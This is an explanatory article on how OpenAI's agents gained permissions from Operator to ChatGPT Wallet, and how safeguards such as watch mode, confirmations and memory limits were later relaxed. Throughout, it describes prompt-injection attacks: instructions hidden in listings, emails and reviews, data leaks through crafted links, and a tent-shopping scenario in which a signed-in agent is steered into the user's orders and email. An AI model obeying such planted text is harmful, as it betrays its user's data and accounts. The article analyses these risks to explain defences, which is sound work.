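# The widening of permissions for OpenAI's agents, from Operator to ChatGPT Wallet

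## OpenAI's agents, their permissions and prompt injection

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has offered agents since January 2025. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions for a user, such as clicking, typing, sending or buying. The first, Operator, could fill in forms and order groceries, but it was meant to hand the browser back to the user whenever a site required a password or card number. By November 2026, OpenAI's agents could stay signed in to websites, change documents in connected apps, work unsupervised for hours, and pay by card once the user had approved the purchase.

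Over the same period nobody found a dependable defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email and the agent that reads them follows them instead of doing its user's task. Each new permission (something a product lets its agent do, with any conditions, such as the user's approval) therefore increased what a successful attacker could make the agent do.

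### How an agent acts

A browser agent works in a loop. Software takes a screenshot of a web page and passes it to the model along with the user's request. The model chooses one action, such as clicking the search box or typing a few words. The software performs that action and takes a new screenshot, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model judges the task finished, or pauses when it gets stuck or needs the user's approval.

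According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the reason for this design is that an agent working from screenshots, with a mouse and keyboard, can use pages built for people without a special connection to each website. The drawback is that the agent can also press every button a person can. Only the model's training, a second model that monitors the first, or the user can stop it from pressing "Send".

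A tool-calling agent works in a similar loop, but without the screen. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the information it needs. To find an invoice, the model writes a structured request that names the email-search tool and the search words. Software then runs the search and returns the result as text. A developer can withhold a permission by leaving a tool off the list. For example, an agent that has a tool for searching email but not for sending it cannot send email through its tools, even if a message it reads contains instructions to do so.

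OpenAI soon combined the two designs. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, had a visual browser, a text-only browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors that linked ChatGPT to outside services such as Gmail (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). At launch, the connectors were read-only. The agent could summarise an inbox or find a free hour in a calendar, but the user had to take over the browser and log in before it could change anything on those services.

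The distinction has since blurred. Websites can now supply tools to the ChatGPT desktop app, for example one that updates a shopping cart, and these work inside the user's signed-in session. OpenAI warns in *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* that they may expose functions the visible page lacks. ChatGPT Work, the company's 2026 general work agent, can also write its own programs. The programmer Simon Willison examined the cloud version in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (2026) and found that its code could reach the internet, by default apparently any address on it. A short list of approved tools does little to restrain an agent that can write its own, at least for tasks that need no password.

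### The products

| Date | Product | What it introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | An agent with its own remote browser, for US subscribers to Pro, a premium plan |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Operator's browser together with a terminal and connectors that could read private data |
| September 2025 | Developer mode | Tools from outside servers, including tools that write, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard |
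| September 2025 | Instant Checkout | Purchases from within a ChatGPT conversation |
| 21 October 2025 | Atlas | A web browser whose agent worked in the user's own browsing session |
| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Tasks lasting hours across apps and files; its cloud browser accepted sign-ins from 25 August |
| 29 September 2026 | Dots | Always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer and browser |
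| 13 November 2026 | ChatGPT Wallet | Card payments by agents, with a security check on every purchase |

Several of these products were short-lived. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent after six months. It launched Instant Checkout in the autumn of 2025 but "quickly pivoted away", according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). By March it had a redesigned service for finding and comparing products. Atlas, whose launch Bowden covered in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Atlas Web Browser* (2025), lasted about ten months, according to Hale's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026).

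What a product let an agent do usually outlasted the product. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work and announced Atlas's retirement. OpenAI moved agentic browsing into its desktop app and an extension for Google Chrome. Buying came back with ChatGPT Wallet. Tracing what happened to a limit therefore means following the permission from product to product.

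OpenAI also made its agents available to more people. Operator launched on one plan in one country, while ChatGPT agent launched on Pro, the cheaper Plus plan and the Team plan for workplaces. OpenAI listed "broader user reach" and access to a terminal among the new risks in its summary of the agent's system card, the published report on a release's tests and safeguards. Dots began on the more expensive plans. About two months later, on 2 December 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide and announced that they were on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations.

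### Five kinds of permission

From Operator to ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI gave its agents permission to read private data, use signed-in accounts, write, spend, and act unsupervised. It granted these permissions at different times and on different conditions, so it helps to consider them separately rather than group them as "access".

Permission to read private data lets an agent see things the public cannot, such as email, calendars and company files. ChatGPT agent's connectors gave almost only this permission. It can expose the data if the agent also has a way to send it out, even though reading alone changes nothing in the user's accounts and so seems the mildest of the five permissions. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

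When an agent uses a signed-in account, the website treats its clicks as the user's own. The site recognises a returning user by cookies, small pieces of data stored in the browser. This permission is broad because the agent can do whatever the site lets that user do. Its scope also depends on whether the agent shares the user's browser session or has its own. Atlas's agent worked in "your current browsing session", according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser keeps its cookies separate from those on the user's device, so the agent is signed in only where the user has signed it in.

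Writing covers any change outside the chat, from editing a spreadsheet to sending an email. ChatGPT Work can revise documents using new messages from the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams, then share the important changes with colleagues. Some of these actions are easy to undo, but sending an email is not, nor is sharing a confidential file once the wrong person has opened it.

Spending is strictly a form of writing, but it belongs in its own category because it moves money and because banks, card networks and merchants also have some control over it. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how spending works in the newest version, ChatGPT Wallet. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute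 for the card number, so that neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real number.

Acting unsupervised is a condition on the other four, and its degree depends on how long the agent runs and who starts the task. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) says that automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes, whereas OpenAI advertises ChatGPT Work as able to continue for hours. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the ChatGPT agent team, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, OpenAI's Isa Fulford said that users started every agent task, and that in future the agent should do things "without you having to even ask". Dots are agents that can start tasks without being asked.

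The remaining measure is how often the agent must stop for a confirmation, in which the user approves a specific action before the agent takes it. This needs to be measured separately from the power to spend, because ChatGPT Wallet lets an agent spend but requires approval every time. OpenAI expects that users will later let agents make purchases without asking, within limits the users set on amounts, categories or periods. That would remove the supervision but leave the agent's power to spend much as it is.

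OpenAI has said at successive launches that the user is in control, but what this means has changed. With Operator, users typed their own passwords and approved each order. With dots, users still approve sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*), but much of their control now lies in instructions they give beforehand. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users set goals and define what a dot may do on its own, with custom rules and a separate check before it acts. A rule written in advance can be stricter than a tired person approving a tenth request, but it may not cover an important case that the user didn't foresee.

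### Prompt injection

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a low-stakes example. A user asks an agent to research apartments that meet certain criteria. One landlord has put an instruction in a listing telling AI agents to choose that apartment whatever the user prefers. When the agent opens the listing, the model receives the instruction along with the rent and floor area, and the agent recommends the wrong apartment. The user loses a little time or, at worst, rents a less suitable apartment.

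OpenAI's second example uses the same trick on an agent with more permissions. The user asks the agent to deal with the night's email. One message misleads the model into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker who wrote it. The trick leads to theft here, rather than a bad recommendation, because the agent can read the mailbox and reply from it.

A language model cannot simply ignore instructions from strangers, because the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the web page all reach it in one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text or image turned into numbers. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything "gets glued together". Conventional software can avoid the equivalent problem by receiving data through a separate channel, which a language model lacks. For example, a programmer can send a database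 the command and a customer's data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command.

Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to give it less weight. OpenAI trains its models this way and calls the method Instruction Hierarchy. The training produces a learned tendency, so an attacker can keep looking for wording that defeats it. A flat rule against obeying content wouldn't work either, because useful tasks often require the agent to follow instructions in what it reads. A user who asks an agent to answer the morning's email wants it to act on a colleague's request for the sales figures. An attacker's message may look much like the colleague's, and the difference is whether the user would want the agent to act on it.

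Models also vary in their responses, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. If an attack works one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that stops 99% of attempts is useful, but it gives less assurance than leaving the agent without a "Send" tool.

In November 2025 OpenAI called resistance to prompt injection "a hard, open problem" and described protections around the model: automated monitors, confined environments for running code, confirmations, and rewards for researchers who report weaknesses. It also advised users to give agents specific tasks, because a broad instruction to review email and take whatever action is needed makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. Ten months later it introduced dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "built to handle everything". That is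 the kind of broad brief OpenAI had told users to avoid, though the extra rules and checks that came with dots may make up for the added risk.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has released agents before solving this problem, and its approach is iterative deployment, which means releasing a product with limits, learning from its use, and adjusting. It introduced Operator as a "safe and iterative rollout" to a small audience and planned to widen access "once we are confident in its safety and usability at scale". With ChatGPT agent, it spoke of continuing to adjust how much oversight users must provide, to make the product more useful while keeping it safe. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) again describes starting with a limited group in order to learn. There is a good case for this approach, because no laboratory can reproduce the whole web or everything users will ask for, and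 a company that sees real attacks can update its monitors quickly.

The doctrine doesn't specify what OpenAI must learn before it lifts a limit. When OpenAI replaced Operator, it reported learning that many requests suited deep research, its tool for writing long reports from many sources, better than an agent that clicks through websites. A small early audience will produce many such findings about usefulness, but it may reveal much less about attackers, who have little reason to target a product few people use.

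In the same launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT agent's "overall risk profile is higher" than Operator's, even with the new safeguards. It stated a threshold for its strictest biological weapons safeguards, which was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and it applied those safeguards without definitive proof that the model had reached that threshold. The post also described training, monitoring and confirmations as defenses against prompt injection, but it set no attack success rate above which OpenAI would have to hold back the agent.

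According to an early version of OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser stopped a task if a site required a login or a payment. OpenAI introduced sign-in on 25 August 2026, less than seven weeks after it launched ChatGPT Work. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes two precautions that came with the change: a second model checks the login request for signs of phishing, and a secure form keeps the password from the agent. Both protect the password, but the user depends on OpenAI's other safeguards against hostile text that the agent reads once it is signed in. According to the later help page, those safeguards "do not eliminate every risk".

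## Launch limits on Operator and ChatGPT agent, and which were relaxed

OpenAI announced that it was letting the cloud browser sign in to websites, and it rewrote the help page. Several limits on its earlier agents, Operator and ChatGPT agent, disappeared with less notice. OpenAI retired the product they applied to, and its help page for the next product doesn't mention them.

### Operator's rules in January 2025

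OpenAI distinguished between a task, which is what the user wants done, and the actions an agent takes to do it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the example of buying shoes, in which the agent searches for a pair, goes to the checkout page and completes the purchase. Only the last action costs the user money. OpenAI ranked tasks and actions by how much harm they could do, to the user or anyone else, and by how easy they were to undo. The agent needed the user's approval or supervision for risky actions such as completing a purchase. OpenAI ruled out a few tasks altogether, including buying and selling shares.

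Under the most general of the resulting limits, Operator was supposed to ask the user for confirmation before finalising "any significant action", such as submitting an order or sending an email. In one example in the system card, Operator selects every message under a Gmail label, then asks before deleting them. OpenAI intended these confirmations mainly to catch the agent's own mistakes. In an early trial without safeguards, the agent had emailed the wrong person and put the wrong date on a medication reminder.

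Operator asked the user to take over the browser to enter passwords or payment details and to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out software. It took no screenshots while the user typed, so the model never received the password. But Operator still had access to the logged-in account after the user handed the browser back.

Watch mode covered some of that remaining risk. On email, financial and other particularly sensitive sites, Operator worked only under the user's close supervision, and the task paused automatically if the user became inactive or left the page. This was inconvenient because users could otherwise leave Operator to run several tasks at once, such as ordering a mug on Etsy in one conversation and booking a campsite in another.

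OpenAI also trained Operator to refuse some tasks even if the user was willing to watch, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions such as deciding on a job application. The system card describes these refusals as a choice made "in this early stage", and OpenAI wrote that it had tuned the first release to be especially cautious. This wording suggested in January 2025 that OpenAI might later drop some of the refusals.

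OpenAI designed these limits mostly to guard against the agent's own mistakes, but it also counted confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "speed bumps for potential attackers". If a web page misled the model, the agent might still stop for approval, or a user might be watching and able to intervene. Relaxing a limit to save users time therefore also removed some protection against prompt injection.

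In an early relaxation outside ChatGPT, OpenAI offered the model behind Operator to selected developers on 11 March 2025. They could run it outside a browser and rewrite its standing instructions. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting the instructions could help someone push the model into actions its policy disallowed. It carried over Operator's checks for prompt injection and sensitive sites as warnings to the developer. It also recommended human oversight but did not require it, whereas Operator's users had to supervise the agent on email sites.

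### What o3 Operator and ChatGPT agent changed

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator's original model with a better one based on o3, its newer reasoning model, but left the agent's permissions unchanged. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) described the same layers of protection. The new version still asked before finalising purchases and emails, required watch mode on high-risk sites such as email, and refused banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. It inherited o3's ability to write code, but OpenAI gave it no terminal to run code in.

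ChatGPT agent came eight weeks later, with more permissions and some new limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had more tools at once. OpenAI therefore restricted the terminal's network access to GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, and only for images and certain datasets, such as widely used government ones. It also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which holds details from a user's earlier chats, so that hostile instructions could not make the agent send those details to an attacker.

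The refusals became more specific with ChatGPT agent, which was meant to refuse to transfer money between financial accounts, gamble, buy regulated goods, or search for personal information that people would expect to stay private. Watch mode became stricter in one way, because supervision now applied for the rest of the task once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account.

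ChatGPT agent could also repeat a finished task on a schedule. OpenAI suggested a metrics report every Monday morning. The user might well be absent when the task ran. Watch mode would presumably pause it if it reached a sensitive site, but OpenAI didn't explain how scheduling and watch mode worked together.

OpenAI wrote "We may revisit this in the future" about each of three restrictions: watch mode, the terminal limits and the memory ban. It said the decision on watch mode would depend on progress with other safeguards and on what it learned from deployment, but it named no such conditions for the terminal or memory.

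### Trained habits and software limits

OpenAI relied on training to make the agents ask for confirmation and refuse forbidden tasks, but they did not always do either. In OpenAI's tests, Operator asked for approval in 92% of the cases that called for it. The written rule against high-stakes financial tasks hardly changed between o3 Operator and ChatGPT agent, but the refusal rate for such tasks in testing fell from 98% to 89%.

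Launch posts and help pages show what OpenAI promised, but not how often the agent kept to it with real users. Even when the wording of a rule stays the same, the agent can become less reliable at following it, or more reliable if the model improves.

The documents are somewhat better evidence for limits that software enforces. A model misled by a hostile web page cannot reveal memory that is turned off, or use a terminal to reach parts of the internet that the terminal cannot access. But outsiders have only OpenAI's description of how these limits worked, and OpenAI said only that watch mode was "intended to require" supervision.

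### The limits and their fate

OpenAI recorded few changes to ChatGPT agent itself. The agent's release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), contain only two entries, one for the launch in July 2025 and one for the extension to Enterprise and Edu plans that August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, which cover all of ChatGPT, have no entry on the agent's memory or watch mode between late August 2025 and the end of October 2026. They don't record the agent's retirement either.

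Most dates in the table are therefore dates when another product or feature appeared or changed. "None" in the reason column means OpenAI gave no reason for the change in its release notes or help pages.

| Limit | Wording at launch | Later wording | Date of change | Reason OpenAI gave | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmations | Operator asks before "any significant action" | Cloud browser asks before actions that are hard to reverse or create a real-world commitment; in apps, users choose when ChatGPT asks | 18 June 2026 (apps); 9 July 2026 (cloud browser) | More user control (apps); none (cloud browser) | Replaced by a user setting in apps; narrowed in the browser |
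| User enters passwords | User takes over Operator's browser | User fills in a secure form that the model cannot see | 25 August 2026 | Users can hand off a task and step away | Kept, with a new method |
| User enters payment details | User takes over Operator's browser | User approves a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, which supplies a payment token | 13 November 2026 | To make paying safe and easy | Narrowed to approval |
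| Watch mode | Close supervision on email and financial sites | Cloud browser continues after the user leaves; no mention of watch mode | 25 August 2026, with signed-in browsing | None | Dropped from the successor's published rules |
| No bank transfers | Operator refuses banking transactions; ChatGPT agent refuses bank transfers | ChatGPT's Finances feature "cannot move money"; no statement for the cloud browser | No recorded change | None | Kept in Finances; unclear in the cloud browser |
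| No high-stakes decisions | Operator refuses, for example, to decide on a job application | ChatGPT agent refuses such decisions when they rest on highly sensitive personal data | 17 July 2025 | None | Narrowed |
| Restricted terminal | GET requests for images and certain datasets | No OpenAI wording; Willison found that ChatGPT Work's code could reach apparently any address | 2026, in ChatGPT Work | None | Dropped in the successor |
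| Memory off | Disabled in ChatGPT agent at launch | Dots have memory | No recorded change for ChatGPT agent; by 28 October 2026 for dots | None | Dropped in dots |
| Read-only connectors | ChatGPT agent can read, but the user must log in through the browser to change anything | Some apps can write, and users choose when ChatGPT asks first | From September 2025; user setting on 18 June 2026 | More user control | Replaced by a user setting |
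| Scheduled tasks | ChatGPT agent can repeat a finished task, for example weekly | Tasks can run hourly, or start when an email arrives | 17 June and 25 August 2026 | Saves repeated checking for updates | Permission expanded |

OpenAI relaxed the limits enforced by software more than the trained habits. It loosened supervision, the memory ban, the terminal restrictions and the read-only rule for connectors, each in at least one later product, but it still promises that its agents will ask for confirmation. It also added other software checks, such as the secure sign-in form and the payment token. These apply at particular moments, while the older limits kept the agent under observation or away from certain data throughout a task.

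The refusal of bank transfers is harder to trace. Finances, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, lets users connect their bank accounts and ask about their spending, but OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT could not move money, pay bills, place trades or file taxes. Finances doesn't need to operate a bank's website, but the cloud browser might. For the browser, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT may restrict an action and that it asks before creating a financial commitment. ChatGPT may still refuse every transfer, but OpenAI doesn't promise this on its help page.

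### Three ways a limit loosens

OpenAI lifted the cloud browser's ban on signing in, the clearest case of it rewriting a rule for an existing product. Notebookcheck pointed out that OpenAI's documentation had said shortly before that users could not sign in. The ban was stricter than the rules for Operator and ChatGPT agent, which both let users log in through takeover mode. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue past the login page, and asked for agent mode back.

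OpenAI expanded scheduled tasks just as openly. From June 2026, users could have ChatGPT check connected apps for changes as often as once an hour. In August, Plus and Pro users could also have ChatGPT Work respond whenever a new Gmail message arrived. This helps someone waiting for an email about registration, but it also lets a stranger start the agent by emailing the user. If the task ran only on Mondays, the agent wouldn't read an attacker's email until the next scheduled run. Actions that need approval still pause until the user reviews them.

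OpenAI seldom gave evidence for such changes. One exception was in September 2026, when it changed the default for new connections to Health, a ChatGPT feature that can read medical records and fitness data. The new default let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time, unless it was doing something sensitive, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow this. The figure is good evidence that people found the requests tiresome, but not that the requests were unnecessary, because a user who turns them off usually has no way of knowing how often hostile text reaches the agent.

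Watch mode stayed in the system card for ChatGPT agent, but it no longer covered every way the agent could read email. Operator had to open an email site in its browser to read a message, which triggered watch mode. ChatGPT agent could also read the message through a Gmail connector, and OpenAI described watch mode as applying when the agent used its visual browser.

The wording on confirmations changed similarly. Operator's rule covered any significant action, while the cloud browser's rule, according to OpenAI, covers actions that are difficult to undo or that bind the user, for example financially or legally. A payment or a booking qualifies under both. An easily reversed edit to a shared record might count as significant under Operator's rule but fall outside the cloud browser's, even if colleagues relied on the wrong figure before it was corrected. OpenAI may still apply the two rules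 identically, since both leave borderline cases to the agent's judgement.

OpenAI's published descriptions of the high-stakes decisions its agents refuse also became narrower. Operator's rule covered deciding on a job application, whatever information was used. ChatGPT agent's system card describes a test of whether the agent refused decisions about housing, employment or credit that were based on highly sensitive personal data. In August 2026 OpenAI suggested that ChatGPT Work could find people who fit a job description and were open to work. Listing candidates is different from choosing whom to hire, but anyone the agent leaves out is unlikely to get an interview.

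The third way to relax a limit is to launch a new product without it. Watch mode was dropped this way in two steps. When ChatGPT Work launched in July 2026, its cloud browser could continue after the user left the conversation, but OpenAI confined it to public pages, so there was no signed-in account to supervise. In August, OpenAI added sign-in and told users they could step away while the browser kept working. Together, these steps allowed an agent to work unattended in signed-in accounts, though neither alone looks like the removal of watch mode. The current help page makes no exception for email or financial sites, but it doesn't list the supported sites, so some email or financial sites may still be blocked.

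In June 2026, OpenAI was still promising ChatGPT agent users watch mode. By September, the product's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, began with a notice that the agent was no longer available, followed by the old text about supervision.

There is a reasonable case for giving up watch mode, which made people sit through the work they wanted the agent to do for them and could detect that a page was open but not whether anyone was reading it. A request for approval just before a payment may get more of the user's attention than twenty minutes of watching a cursor move. But a confirmation helps only when the agent recognises that an action needs one. Someone watching might also notice the agent opening the wrong message, or copying private details into a form, before it reached a step that needed confirmation.

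OpenAI had written that experience from deployment would inform any decision on watch mode, and ChatGPT agent was available for about a year. The company may have found that supervision rarely caught anything, or watch mode may have been incompatible with a product meant to run for hours. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't reported in its release notes or help pages how often users stopped the agent in watch mode, or whether they had caught a mistake or an attack.

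Even less is documented about memory. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside catalogue entry, lists access to chat history and stored memories among the agent's features, but also notes that OpenAI disabled memory at launch. The listed features may describe ChatGPT in general. Dots have memory. When OpenAI let users text their dots in October 2026, it said a dot would have the same memory by text as in the app. ChatGPT Work probably uses memory too, because OpenAI makes it unavailable in projects whose memory is separate from the user's other chats. OpenAI disabled memory in 2025 because an attacker might extract it, and a later agent that reads email and remembers its user faces the same danger unless other safeguards prevent it.

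Other changes added restrictions. By default, the cloud browser asks permission before it visits a new website, a check that OpenAI did not list among Operator's safeguards. Users can instead let ChatGPT review addresses and ask only about suspicious ones, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. In June 2026, OpenAI offered all logged-in users Lockdown Mode, which restricts live browsing, agent mode and other features that use the network. These restrictions make it harder for a prompt injection to send data out. The mode is off unless the user, or an administrator of a workplace account, turns it on.

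## Signed-out and signed-in browsing, from Atlas to the Chrome extension

Lockdown Mode limits the damage from prompt injection by restricting what an agent can do on the network. Another way to limit it is to keep the agent out of the user's accounts unless a task needs them. OpenAI offered that option when it launched Atlas, and many of its later changes to browsing affected which accounts an agent could use and who made that decision.

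### What a signed-in session gives an agent

When someone logs in to a website, the site checks the password, and perhaps a code from a phone, then gives the browser a cookie containing an identifier. The browser attaches that cookie to every later request to the site, so an agent working in the browser needs no password. When the agent clicks "Orders", the site shows the user's orders.

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that such a cookie opens the account without the password or the second factor. Hiding the password from the model, as OpenAI has done since Operator, therefore doesn't limit what the agent can do after login.

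With Operator's remote browser, the user gave the agent access to accounts by logging in to one site at a time. An agent in the user's own browser starts with access to every site where the user is already signed in, which might include email, a bank, an employer's systems and a dozen shops. The user then has to remove access instead of granting it, and few people could list all of those sites.

Sharing a browser with an agent also weakens the separation between websites. Browsers stop code on one website from reading pages that belong to another, so a hostile shopping page can't copy messages from a Gmail tab. But an agent can read the messages in one tab and type them into another. If hidden text on the shopping page misleads the agent, the attacker may be able to reach any account open in that browser.

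### Atlas at launch

Operator and ChatGPT agent had used remote browsers. Atlas put the agent in the user's own browser, which could import bookmarks, saved passwords and history from an older one. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) announced agent mode as a preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. In one example the agent takes a recipe, finds a grocery shop, fills a cart and orders the food. In another it reads a team's old documents and compiles a brief.

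According to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or open other apps or the user's files. It also had no access to saved passwords, autofill data, or ChatGPT's memories. Without saved passwords, a misled agent couldn't log in to a site where the user had no open session.

These limits did little to protect accounts the user was already signed in to. An attacker couldn't use the agent to read a saved bank password, but might use it to click around inside the bank's website. To protect those accounts, OpenAI relied on the model's training, confirmations and a pause. Operator was supposed to ask before any significant action, but OpenAI wrote only that it had trained Atlas's agent to ask before "many important actions".

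The ban on using memories also had an exception. The agent could not use what ChatGPT remembered from the user's chats, but according to OpenAI's help page, it could use Atlas's "browser memories", optional notes on pages the user had visited, if the user had turned them on.

Atlas's version of watch mode was meant to pause the agent on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, unless the user had the tab active. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, tried it on an online bank and on GitHub, where programmers store code. Watch mode did not seem to start on either site, and the agent carried on after he switched to another application. The test was small, and the tab may still have counted as active because he left the browser without changing tabs. If so, the agent could keep working in a bank account while the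 user was looking at another application.

Logged-out mode was the most effective limit on the agent's access to accounts, but it was optional. In this mode the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies and entered an account only with the user's specific approval. OpenAI said the mode was meant to limit the agent's access to sensitive data and the risk that it would act on websites as the user. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) also described a site-by-site control over logins and quoted a warning from agent mode that attackers might break the safeguards and "take actions as you on logged in sites".

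### Stuckey's advice and Willison's reply

On launch day, Willison complained that the main defence seemed to be the user watching the agent at all times. The next day, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published a longer account of the safeguards. He recommended logged-out mode for tasks that required no action in the user's accounts. He wrote that logged-in mode was most appropriate for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites", such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, which he considered generally safer than a broad request about email.

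Stuckey called prompt injection an unsolved problem and expected attackers to spend significant time and resources on it. To counter it, OpenAI combined training and monitoring with a rapid response to new attacks.

Willison agreed with much of this. He thought logged-out mode "very smart", and he liked the rapid response because OpenAI can look for new attacks across all its users, which should leave each attack only a short time to work. But he objected that layered defences might create "a false sense of security". He argued that a motivated attacker will find an attack that is harder but still possible, and repeated his view that 99% is a failing grade in application security. He also thought it unfair to make ordinary users decide when signing in was safe.

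Both men accepted that some attacks would succeed, but they disagreed about whether making attacks rarer is enough to justify signing the agent in. The answer depends on the attacker. If someone plants the same hidden text on thousands of pages, OpenAI may notice the first victims and protect the rest, but an attack written for a single company's finance director gives it no earlier victims to learn from. Willison's remark about false security is a claim about how users behave. He offered no evidence for it, and the warning in agent mode counts somewhat against it.

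Stuckey's advice is hard to follow because a trustworthy site can carry text from people the user has no reason to trust. In November 2025, OpenAI described an attacker hiding instructions in a review or in a comment on a travel listing. A user following the advice has to consider everyone who can post on a site, as well as the company that runs it.

### One shopping task in both modes

Suppose a user asks the agent to compare tent prices at three shops, then put the cheapest tent in the basket at a shop where the user has an account. One of the product pages has a review with hidden instructions for AI agents.

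In logged-out mode, the agent visits the shops without access to the user's accounts. The review might persuade the agent to recommend a worse or more expensive tent. The review might also make it leak information by requesting a web address that contains the information, which the attacker's server then records. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* explains this method. OpenAI has safeguards against it, and an attacker who got past them could obtain only what the user typed in the request, perhaps a budget or a home town, and whatever the agent had read during the task. The agent cannot reach the user's orders, saved cards or email, even if the review misleads it completely.

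In logged-in mode, the same review can direct the agent to the user's order history and delivery address. The agent could fill the basket with other goods or try to place an order with a saved card. It should ask before buying, but it might not ask before opening a page that shows the user's address. It could also leave the shop and open the user's email. Researchers at Brave, another browser company, demonstrated a similar attack on the Fellou browser, which opened Gmail and passed on private data after its user told it only to visit a web page. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX later tricked Atlas into bypassing its guardrails.

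Splitting the task avoids much of this. The user can have the agent compare prices while signed out, then ask it to add one named tent to the basket while signed in, so that the signed-in agent reads one product page instead of a dozen. The second request should go in a new conversation, because the hostile review may otherwise still be in the model's context. The user can also add the tent to the basket themselves in a few seconds.

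Another option is to start the agent logged out and approve a login only at the shop it needs. A misled agent could then misuse the shop account but not the user's email account, which would still be logged out. OpenAI designed sign-in for the cloud browser similarly in August 2026.

### Sign-in in the cloud browser

Before that, OpenAI made several changes to Atlas. One week after launch, it gave the agent its own clipboard, so the agent no longer had access to whatever the user had just copied, which might be a password. In January 2026 it let users import cookies from Chrome, which presumably let both them and the agent in logged-in mode start Atlas already signed in to many of the same sites. In February it made the agent more persistent at tedious work. OpenAI's example was going through hundreds of emails to extract action items, and any email from a stranger could mislead the agent.

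Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. Sixteen days later, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work began to accept logins. When the agent reaches a login page, it pauses while a second model checks for phishing. The user can then look at the address, a preview of the form and the live page before entering a username and password in the secure form. The agent can't see them, and OpenAI doesn't store them.

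The remote browser keeps the cookie, so the agent can use the account again in later tasks until the session expires or the user clears that site's data in ChatGPT's settings. Voorhees signed in to two sites from an iPhone and found he could use the same sessions from a Mac. This is convenient, but after several months the remote browser could be signed in to nearly as many accounts as the browser on the user's computer. The user would have approved each one, though perhaps long ago and for a different task.

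Site settings control which websites the agent can open, and so which of the user's accounts it can reach. Under "Always ask", the default, the user approves each new website before the agent opens it. Under "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the address and asks the user only if it seems unsafe. "Always allow" lets the agent open any site, and OpenAI marks it as not recommended. Users can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting. Permission to open a site doesn't cover purchases or bookings, for which the agent should still ask.

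In the tent example, "Always ask" would interrupt the agent before it went from the shop to the user's email, unless the user had already allowed the email site. "Auto approve" might not, because Gmail's address is safe. The danger comes from the agent's reason for going there, which can't be determined from the address.

Signing in was awkward at first. Voorhees couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on his Mac, some websites blocked the login, and on one he had to solve several CAPTCHAs himself. A remote browser is unfamiliar to websites. An agent in the user's own browser avoids many of these problems, which may help explain why OpenAI kept developing both.

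### Back in the user's own browser

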